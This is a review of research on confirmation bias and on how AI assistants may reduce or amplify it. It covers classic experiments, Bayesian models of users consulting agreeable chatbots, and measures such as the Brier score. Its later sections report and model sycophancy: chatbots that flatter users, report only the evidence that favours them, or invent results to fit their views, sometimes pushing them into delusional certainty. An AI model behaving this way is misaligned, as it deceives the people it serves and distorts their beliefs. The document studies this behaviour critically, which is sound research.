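# Can AI assistants reduce confirmation bias, and how should their help with truth-seeking be evaluated?

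## Confirmation bias and the ways an assistant could change it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence in ways that favour one's existing belief. Psychologists have tested for it in the laboratory since about 1960, but Francis Bacon had already complained in 1620 that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it". People now take their questions to AI assistants, chatbots that run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Within seconds, an assistant can show a person evidence they have neglected or write a fluent case for what they already thought.

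People are usually unaware of their own confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the experiments, contrasts the bias with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Someone with confirmation bias builds the same sort of case while believing that they are weighing the evidence.

Confirmation bias has three parts. Biased search affects which evidence a person looks for, and it includes selective exposure, which means choosing sources that agree with one's view over sources that do not. Biased interpretation affects what the person makes of the evidence, and biased recall affects what they remember later. An assistant might reduce one of these without changing the others. For example, a balanced reading list could make a person's search less biased, but it would not help them interpret the evidence fairly if they dismissed the sources they disagreed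 with.

Recall gets less attention than the other two, but there is evidence that it is biased too. Greenwald (1986) lists studies in which people selectively retrieved information that fitted their hypotheses, opinions or self-image. In work by Deanna Kuhn that Nickerson reviews, children and young adults misremembered either the evidence or their theories, so that the two seemed to fit better than they had. Nickerson also reports that people tend to come up with reasons for their own side of a controversy, but can produce reasons for the other side when explicitly asked. This is encouraging for anyone designing an assistant, because an assistant can easily ask.

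### Wason's number task

The classic demonstration of biased search is a puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason showed 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the numbers fit a simple rule. To find the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and the experimenter said whether each set fit. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

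Most students began with a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. Every such set also fits the true rule, so the answer was yes each time and the students got no evidence against their guess. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have shown that the guess was wrong, because the answer would still have been yes even though the numbers don't go up by two.

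Of the 29 students, six announced the right rule at the first attempt, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has since set language models the same kind of puzzle, reports that 21 of the students eventually found the rule. The six who were right at the first attempt differed from the rest in their choice of tests. For every set that fitted their stated reasons, they tried an average of 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. Those 22 also stopped testing sooner, after fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the six.

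Students tended to keep their first ideas. In 18 of those 22 cases, the reason a student gave for the first set reappeared as at least part of the wrong rule. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students more often than not followed up with a set that still fitted it. One student announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer two and learned that this was wrong. She later announced the same rule in different words, that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, and gave up after 45 minutes.

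### When testing for a "yes" is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that Wason's students followed a positive test strategy, meaning they tested a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a "yes". For years psychologists had read the puzzle as proof that people try to confirm their ideas when they ought to try to refute them, but a positive test can also refute a hypothesis. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tried 1, 3, 5 to check "goes up by two" would have been told "no" and learned that the guess was wrong.

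Positive tests fail in Wason's task because the true rule, by design, covers everything the guess covers and more. Every set that goes up by two is also an increasing set, so no positive test can come back negative. Klayman and Ha give an everyday counterpart, a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are what sells a product when in fact any visual advertising would. Each new commercial works, which seems to confirm the belief. The manufacturer discovers the mistake only by paying for an advertisement that he or she expects to flop.

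Outside that arrangement, positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose a disease affects 100 people in a population of 10,000, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. The hypothesis then makes 40 errors of inclusion (healthy people whom it flags) and 40 errors of omission (sick people whom it misses). Examining a flagged person, a positive test, exposes an error 40% of the time. Examining an unflagged person, a negative test, exposes one about 0.4% of the time. In general, if a share *b* of all cases has the property and the hypothesis picks out an equal share, a positive test is (1 − *b*)/*b* times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative test. In this example *b* is 1%, so the factor is 99. The advantage reverses only when more than half of all cases have the property, and Klayman and Ha think that most real questions concern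 rarer things.

So "look for cases that don't fit" is poor general advice. It is more useful to look where an error would most probably show, but that depends on how the guess relates to the truth, which the person usually doesn't know. A small change in presentation can still help. Klayman and Ha describe a variant by Ryan Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter sorted each set into one of two classes, named DAX and MED, instead of saying yes or no. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses, tested both positively, and solved the puzzle far more often.

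### The same evidence, read from two sides

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) used a subject that its participants cared about, the death penalty, unlike the ascending numbers in Wason's experiment. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents and gave each of them two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. Participants saw the results, then the methods together with critics' objections, and rated both studies on scales from −8 to 8. The researchers paired each method with the deterrence result for some participants and the opposite result for others, so the quality of the method could not explain a preference for either result.

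Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, according to figures that Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce. Opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points better. Ratings of how convincing the studies were split the same way. This is a clear example of biased interpretation, and a later experiment on violent video games, *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the same pattern. People who believed the games had effects gave an average quality rating of 4.71 to a study that found an effect and 3.21 to one that found none, while sceptics gave 3.36 and 4.15. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) explains how this happens. People spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs than on agreeable ones and searched harder for refutations, and so judged those arguments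 weaker.

The 1979 experiment is more famous for a further claim, that mixed evidence drives opposed camps further apart. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. The evidence for this claim is much weaker, because the students estimated their own change and there was no comparison group that read something else. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) reran the procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern, with even larger reported shifts. But they also randomly assigned other participants to different amounts of evidence for and against, and across those groups both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of what they had read. They found no sign in three survey experiments that opposing evidence hardens people's views, and they add that no replication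 measuring attitudes before and after has found the camps moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called polarisation a real but infrequent outcome.

People judge evidence partly by its conclusion, but a study they criticize can still shift their views. The better experiments suggest that showing people contrary evidence doesn't usually backfire. If it did, an assistant that supplied such evidence would be doing harm.

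### Three things that look like confirmation bias

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by what a person wants to be true, as when a smoker who hopes cancer statistics are wrong looks for faults in them. It overlaps with confirmation bias but is distinct from it. Nickerson separates motivated from unmotivated forms of the bias and holds that good evidence exists for both. Calming people down or lowering the stakes would have done little for Wason's students, who had no reason to want one answer over another.

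Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can lead people towards true or false beliefs, depending on what the machine recommends. Someone who drops a false belief merely because a chatbot called it false has overcome their attachment to that belief, but may have done so by deferring to the chatbot. If the chatbot's next answer were wrong, they would be no better able to notice.

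Justified confidence is the hardest of the three to tell apart from bias because the two can look identical from outside. For example, a doctor might give a claim a prior probability (the probability before seeing new evidence) of 90%. A new study then finds a result that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds that the claim is true fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the posterior probability (the probability after seeing the evidence) is 75%. The doctor still believes the claim and has made no mistake. It would be a mistake to ignore the study because of its conclusion while accepting an equally good study that supports the claim. Nickerson describes a subtler version of this mistake, in which people consider how well an observation fits their own hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. Rain after a rain dance fits the theory that the dance works, but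 it fits the theory that the dance doesn't work about equally well, so it is almost no evidence for either.

Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that two groups can move apart on the same evidence even when both evaluate it without bias. Someone evaluating an AI assistant therefore has to consider what the evidence warranted, and can't conclude that a user reasoned badly just because the user stayed confident or ended further from the opposing camp.

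### Considering the opposite

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility was an easy and fairly effective remedy for confirmation bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two parallel experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by wording the materials so that the opposite possibility stood out. For comparison, they told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

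In both experiments, asking participants to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than asking them to be fair did. If participants had only wanted to please the experimenter, asking them to be fair would have worked better, because that request makes the experimenter's hopes more obvious. More likely, people already think they are being fair and need something specific to do.

Why it works is less settled. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such techniques, people who face an opposing possibility may just settle on a view halfway between the two, or may feel less certain and move towards the middle. Either would look like less bias, but it would not be truth-seeking, because a person who was right to begin with would move away from the truth.

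It may also matter whether people come up with counter-arguments themselves. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares a technique in which people write at least three counter-arguments with one in which they receive three ready-made. An assistant will tend to supply the counter-arguments unless its designers decide otherwise.

### Where an assistant can act

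An assistant's first chance to reduce confirmation bias is in how the question is worded. Citing earlier work on search engines, Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that people often type "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would serve them better, and do not notice the slant. In *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, a conceptual article with no original data, Du (2025) expects chatbots to do worse with questions like "Why is theory X definitely true?", because the most likely continuation of a leading question is an answer that accepts its premise. An assistant could instead reword the question neutrally before answering, or ask what result would count against the theory.

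An assistant can also change which evidence people see. A search engine filters existing pages, whereas a language model, as Batista and Griffiths point out, writes new material on request. Du stresses that an answer may contain no false sentences and still leave out the main objection, an omission that readers are unlikely to notice if they have never met the argument. But an assistant makes it almost effortless to find the best opposing study, which few people did when it took an afternoon in a library. Klayman and Ha's analysis suggests that the one case most likely to expose a mistake is more useful than a large amount of contrary material. Giving both sides equal space would mislead readers when the evidence strongly favors one.

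An assistant could most obviously help with interpretation by correcting the uneven scrutiny that Edwards and Smith found. It could ask the same questions about sample, method and alternative explanations whether or not the reader welcomes a study's findings. But a reader can also make the scrutiny more uneven by asking the assistant for flaws only in findings he or she dislikes. *How AI can fuel confirmation bias* describes AI as a tool that could serve truth-seeking, but that people may prefer to use for generating elaborate justifications of what they already believe or want to believe.

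When a person is making a final judgement, an assistant can ask how sure they are and why. It can also bring back points from earlier in the conversation that favoured the other side, which helps somewhat against biased recall. But it can also simply state a verdict in a confident tone. The person over-relies on the assistant if they accept a wrong verdict when their own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Du argues that long conversations add another risk, because an assumption from an early message becomes part of the text that later answers must fit, so the assistant becomes less likely to contradict it with every turn.

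### Sycophancy

Much of the possible harm comes from sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant is not sycophantic merely because it agrees with a user who is correct.

Batista and Griffiths trace the tendency partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Usually, people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If people choose agreeable answers over accurate ones even slightly too often, thousands of small adjustments push the chatbot towards agreement, even if no developer intended it. Du adds that developers tune chatbots to be polite and centred on the user, and sometimes instruct them to stay out of contentious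 debates, which may make them even less likely to challenge a premise.

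## Theoretical models of a person who consults an agreeable AI

Economists and cognitive scientists have recently asked whether an agreeable assistant would mislead even someone with no bias. Their models describe a Bayesian, a person who revises each belief exactly as probability theory requires, and vary what the assistant does and what the person knows about it.

Bayes' rule is the formula for such revisions. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if the odds are 4:1 and the likelihood ratio is 10, the new odds are 40:1, a probability of about 0.976.

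### Evidence sampled from the user's own guess

In Batista and Griffiths's model, a user gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h)*. The user picks one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot that guess, so someone who gives a hypothesis an 80% chance names it 80% of the time. The chatbot answers with a new piece of data *d*, and the user updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule.

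An unbiased chatbot ignores the user's guess and draws its data from the real world. Each new piece of data then reduces, on average, the odds of a hypothesis that predicts real data worse than its rival, and these reductions multiply. The user's belief concentrates on whichever hypothesis predicts best. If the true hypothesis is among those the user considers, belief in it approaches 1.

A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from the world as it would be if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. To find the average result, Batista and Griffiths weight each possible new belief by how often it comes about:

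average new belief in *h* = sum over all *d* of [*p(d|h)* × *p(h)* / *P(d)*] × *Q(d)*

Here *p(d|h)* is the probability of the chatbot's answer *d* if *h* is true. *P(d)* is how probable the user thinks that answer is across all the hypotheses, and *Q(d)* is how often the chatbot gives it. Because users guess in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot answers as though each guess were true, *P(d)* and *Q(d)* are equal and cancel. The remaining terms add up to *p(h)*, the belief that users started with.

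Suppose a user is trying to find a rule about sets of three numbers, as in Wason's task. Ten sets fit a narrow rule, and 100 sets, including the same ten, fit a wide rule. The user gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.8 and the wide rule 0.2, and assumes that the assistant picks its examples at random from the sets that fit the true rule. Under that assumption, each of the ten shared sets has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked if the narrow rule is true and a 1 in 100 chance if the wide rule is true. One confirming example therefore multiplies the odds by ten and raises the user's belief in the narrow rule from 0.8 to about 0.976. A second raises it to about 0.998.

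Yet the average over all users stays at 0.8, because a few of them guess the wide rule and usually see an example that rules the narrow one out:

| User's guess | Example the assistant gives | Share of users | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Fits both rules | 80% | 0.976 |
| Wide | Fits both rules | 2% | 0.976 |
| Wide | Fits only the wide rule | 18% | 0 |

If users stick to their guesses, about 80% end up certain of the narrow rule and 20% certain of the wide one, whichever rule is true. But if the wide rule is true, an unbiased assistant's first example would rule out the narrow rule nine times out of ten, lowering average belief in it from 0.8 to about 0.1.

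The result depends on the assumption that the user takes the assistant's examples as independent evidence about the world. A user who knew that the assistant had chosen an example to fit the guess would realise that it was equally likely under either rule, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 4:1. Similarly, when Wason's students proposed 8, 10, 12 and heard "yes", the answer did not help them tell the two rules apart, because both predicted it. If the assistant produces 8, 10, 12 instead, the set is still uninformative, but a user who assumes it is independent will take it as evidence for the guess.

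The finding that average belief doesn't move depends more on the model's assumptions than the finding that individuals grow surer. If every user named the rule they thought more likely, instead of guessing in proportion to belief, they would all name the narrow rule, and their belief in it would rise to 0.976. Batista and Griffiths also tested the model in an experiment on people, described in a later section, and confidence rose with an ordinary chatbot.

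### Users who expect to be flattered

People who use chatbots every day may well have noticed that chatbots tend to agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, model users who expect this and correct for it. They use the model to explain their own experiment, in which advice from a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, so the experiment is not an independent test of the model.

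Suppose two people are forecasting next year's change in share prices. An optimist expects a 10% rise and a pessimist expects a 10% fall. The AI has its own imperfect estimate, but it gains something by agreeing with each user and loses something by straying from its estimate. As a compromise, it shifts the estimate by an amount *β* in the direction the user already leans. Users can't see *β*, but they know its average value, *β̄*, and subtract that from what they hear. Each then takes a weighted average of their own forecast and the corrected message, with a weight of *w* on the message. The advice changes the gap between the two people as follows:

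change in gap = *w* × [2(*β* − *β̄*) − starting gap]

Suppose the AI's estimate is a 2% rise, *w* is 0.5, and the AI shifts its answer 6 points towards each user's view, as users expect. It tells the optimist to expect an 8% rise and the pessimist a 4% fall. Both correct for the shift, recover the 2% estimate and move halfway towards it. The optimist now expects a 6% rise and the pessimist a 4% fall, so the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 10. A shift of 60 points would give the same result if users expected it. If the AI shifted by 10 points when users expected 6, the gap would shrink only to 14. The gap would grow only if the shift exceeded what users expected by more than 10 points, half the starting gap.

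Conlon and Schwardmann call users naive if they underestimate the AI's sycophancy, and in their model such users converge less. But in this example even people who expected no flattery would end up closer together, 16 points apart, because the AI's messages still contain its estimate. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot has no such estimate to pass on, since it builds its examples from the user's guess alone. The two models therefore differ in whether an agreeable answer contains any information, as well as in whether users recognize the flattery.

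Both forecasters move towards the AI's estimate, so if that estimate is badly wrong, they converge on a mistake. In the model, sycophancy can still do harm when users judge it correctly on average. The weight *w* is the variance of the user's own belief divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the AI's error and the variance of its sycophancy. If an assistant flatters by a different amount each time, users can't tell how much to subtract, and they rightly pay less attention to it.

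There is some reason to expect sycophancy to vary. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable in the user's field as it advertises. If users check answers at a constant rate, the company does best with exaggerated answers that push away from what the user believes. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. People do seem to check this way, since Edwards and Smith found that they search harder for faults in arguments they dislike. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the amount of sycophancy also depends on how reliable the AI is in a given field. A user who had learned how much to discount the AI's answers about cooking could therefore discount its medical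 answers by the wrong amount.

Some people also probably don't discount filtered evidence. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) tested whether people correct for such filtering when they know exactly how it works. Each participant and five computer players received a number from 50 to 150 and joined a high or a low group, depending on whether the number was above or below 100. Participants then saw mostly numbers from their own group and had to estimate an average that depended on everyone's numbers. They could work out that a hidden number must belong to the other group, so for someone in the high group it would be 70 on average.

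In one round, a participant with 130 saw 130, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an estimate of 110, and ignoring them gives 130. The correct answer was 106. Some participants corrected fully for the hidden numbers, but many gave exactly the answer that comes from ignoring them. Drawing participants' attention to the players whose numbers were hidden led most to correct fully. Seeing other people's conflicting answers made hardly any difference. The discounting user modelled by Conlon and Schwardmann and the trusting user modelled by Batista and Griffiths may therefore both exist, in which case an average over the two would not describe either.

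### Long conversations and false certainty

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues try to explain why some people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Two of them, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them.

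In the model, a user considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident in each answer. In each round the user voices one answer, chosen at random with probability equal to their current confidence in it. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports on one of them. With probability *π* it responds sycophantically, reporting whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if that means inventing a result. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The user then updates their belief. The bot isn't designed to promote either answer, so any lasting delusion comes from the repeated interaction.

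Each report multiplies a trusting user's odds on the answer it favours by 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of the false answer once reports favouring it outnumber the others by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of *π*. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and significantly more common with *π* as low as 0.1. When the bot was always sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. A bot that made up results at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of giving false information.

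Stopping the bot from making things up reduced spirals in the simulations but didn't eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which true evidence to report. When the user voices the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. A real assistant has many more facts to choose from, and with ten pieces of evidence the chance would be over 99%.

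Warning the user is another remedy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows how the bot works but has to estimate during the conversation how sycophantic it is. Spirals became much rarer, but at values of *π* from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. From 0.6 upwards, spirals declined because the user quickly noticed the flattery and stopped relying on the bot. The most dangerous bot for a wary user is therefore one that gives enough honest answers to remain credible. Users who stopped relying on the bot avoided delusion but learned little, and most stayed near 50%.

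Oddly, informed users were more likely to spiral when the remedies were combined and the bot was truthful than when it invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for users to detect.

Chandra and colleagues explain how a user who understands the bot's strategy can still fall for it by comparing the bot to a prosecutor who can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows how the prosecutor selects evidence. Probability theory limits how often this can happen. A user who starts at 50% and has a correct model of the bot can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. Such errors are therefore rare among informed users, but Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase is dangerous across a billion users.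 Their result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's model, which describes average outcomes, because most informed users might learn something from a flattering assistant while a few are badly deceived.

In a follow-up, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) also give the user biases and a love of flattery. Their model has two stable states of opinion, one delusional and one objective, and the user may switch between them.

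### Correlation neglect

People can also become overconfident without anyone flattering them, if they count the same evidence twice. Correlation neglect means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly share a source, as when a reader takes two newspaper stories from one press agency as separate confirmation.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) used a guessing task to demonstrate that people can count the same information more than once. In one round, four computers produced the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. Some participants saw these four numbers. Others saw the 12 and then its average with each of the remaining three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group could work out the original estimates from these numbers, so both groups had the same information. Simply averaging the second group's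 four numbers would give 9.88, which is too high because the 12 contributes to all of them.

Enke and Zimmermann score participants on a scale from 0 for full correction to 1 for full neglect. They report a median score of 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without. Most people scored near 0 or near 1. The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. When participants worked with both kinds of message and could compare them, the vast majority gave rational answers. In a simpler version with just two messages, the median score fell to 0.

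The mistake can be serious when one of the sources is an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the AI judge independently. If the AI had only repeated the doctor's reasoning, the chance would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who neglected the overlap would believe it was 83.1%.

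An assistant with memory can create this overlap by storing what users tell it. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle stored memories, uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for answers that favour a user's remembered beliefs when the question calls for a neutral reply. Suppose a user starts at even odds on a claim and reaches 80%, or odds of 4:1, from their own evidence, and the assistant also answers 80%. If the assistant had separate evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16:1, or about 94%. If it only echoed the user's earlier messages, the right answer would still be 80%. A user who overlooks the echo would move to 94%. Thaler and Wang (2026) point out in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, the registration of a trial on AI memory, that such a user looks just like someone with confirmation bias.

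Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. Extra information can never hurt a perfect Bayesian, but in their model it can hurt someone who neglects overlap and so counts the shared evidence twice. If the AI has little to add, the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new information. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the model, in which a weak enough AI makes such a user less accurate whenever overlap exceeds 1 − *t*/2, where *t* is the user's trust in the AI. At *t* = 1, the user doesn't discount the AI's evidence at all, and accuracy falls if they already have more than half of it. Lower trust gives some protection because it reduces the weight of the evidence that the user counts twice.

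Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from data on people who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Trust was only 0.285, and at that level the danger zone starts at an overlap of about 0.86. Measured overlap was far lower, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The data rule out complete neglect but aren't enough to determine how much partial neglect there was. These results are mildly reassuring about exam-style questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, but they are weak evidence about an assistant that has read months of someone's political opinions, where overlap could be much higher.

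### Observations that would tell the models apart

Average beliefs alone could be misleading. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the average in each camp stays the same while individuals move towards certainty in either direction. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the averages of opposing camps move closer together. To distinguish these outcomes, an experimenter needs each person's belief before and after the conversation. Even a test for belief entrenchment, in which beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned, could miss the false certainty in Batista and Griffiths's model, because for every group of users who rise from 0.8 to 0.976, enough others fall to zero to offset the rise.

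Another useful test would change users' expectations but not the chatbot, by telling half of them exactly how it picks its examples. Batista and Griffiths's users should then stop gaining confidence from examples that merely fit their guess. If they still gained confidence, the problem would be a failure to use what they knew, as with many of Enke's participants. Conlon and Schwardmann's model implies that a warning helps only people who had underestimated the flattery, and that an unusually sycophantic assistant should distort decisions less once people are used to it.

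Short experiments can't settle whether Chandra and colleagues are right about spirals. With the settings in their model, a trusting user needs at least twelve rounds to reach 99% confidence in a falsehood, so a study with three or four exchanges would produce no spirals even if the model were correct. A proper test would need long conversations, large samples and several levels of sycophancy, and it would count the people who end up certain of something false. If the model is correct, that count should rise steadily with sycophancy among trusting users but peak at an intermediate level among wary users facing a bot that can invent evidence.

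Kong and colleagues estimate correlation neglect from a distinct pattern in how users weigh the AI's answer. Users who notice overlap give the answer less weight as the overlap grows, while users who neglect it give the answer the same weight however large the overlap is. Turning an assistant's memory on for some people and off for others would vary the overlap, and Thaler and Wang's trial is set up to do this.

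## Measuring whether a person reasons better

A conversation with an assistant can change someone's opinion without improving their reasoning. Suppose a person gives a true claim a 30% chance, then moves to 80% after the assistant argues for it confidently. Their belief is now more accurate, but if an equally confident case for a false claim would have moved them just as far, the assistant has only persuaded them. Someone who reasons better responds more to strong evidence than to weak evidence, whichever side it favours, and can still do so when the assistant is wrong or switched off.

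Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure, even when the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Each person got four questions, chosen so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. The probability that a typical participant gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%, and the share of questions that participants got right rose from 55% to 71%. They would have got 75% right by copying the model every time.

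User satisfaction is even less informative. Since people rarely notice their own bias, they may well rate an assistant highly for helping them build a one-sided case, and they might give a lower rating to one that helped them more by finding the flaw in their favourite argument.

### Scores for questions with known answers

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. When people state probabilities, researchers usually count an answer as correct if the person gave the correct option more than 50%, so someone who was 51% sure of it scores the same as someone who was 99% sure.

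Accuracy can also rise because the assistant supplied the answers. A person and an AI working together may do better than either alone without reasoning well. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which such teams had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This rule works well as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but it requires no skill at judging the model's arguments.

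The Brier score takes confidence into account:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study of how to measure truth-seeking in language models, reports that the combined forecast of a human crowd scores about 0.15 on forecasting questions.

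People get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a person who is right to be 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.29 if they exaggerate to 99%.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, needs a separate check. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, uses a common version:

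overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Someone who is 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. This number can mislead because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out, so researchers often compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. A person can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster says 50% for all ten and is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.16.

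Accuracy and the Brier score sometimes rank groups differently. Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But their Brier score was worse by 0.046, which chance is unlikely to explain. A group can be right more often and still score worse if it is too sure of its mistakes or too unsure of its correct answers. Researchers also need to check how others have calculated the score, because some add up the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles it.

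Another way to use probabilities is to measure how far a person moved towards the truth:

change in log-odds = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities that the person gave to the true answer before and after, and ln is the natural logarithm. Moving from 50% to 75% triples the odds, as does moving from 75% to 90%, so both score ln 3, or about 1.10. This measure fits Bayes' rule because equally strong evidence gets the same score whatever the starting probability. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the typical probability on the right answer rose from 52% to 75%, a change of 1.02.

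Unlike the Brier score, this measure improves when people exaggerate their confidence. Suppose an AI is right on three questions out of four, and users start at 50% on each. If they move to 75% on whatever the AI answers, the average change in log-odds is 0.55 and their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.19. If they move to 99% instead, the average change is 2.30, but their Brier score improves only to 0.245. An experimenter who looked only at log-odds would prefer the assistant that made people overconfident.

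Answers of 0% and 100% are a further problem because their log-odds are infinite. Recchia and colleagues treated them as 1% and 99%. With the 99% limit, a person who moves from 90% to 100% on a true answer gains 2.40 in log-odds, but with a limit of 99.9% they would gain 4.71.

### Separating the person's contribution from the AI's

All of these scores can improve through deference to a good AI. To find out whether a person can tell its good answers from its bad ones, researchers can split accuracy by whether the AI was right:

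overall accuracy = *r* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Here *r* is the share of questions that the AI gets right. If *r* is 75%, someone who always copies the AI gets all of the questions it gets right and none of the ones it gets wrong, so their overall accuracy is 75%. Someone who gets 85% of the first group and 45% of the second has the same overall accuracy, but catches nearly half of the AI's mistakes.

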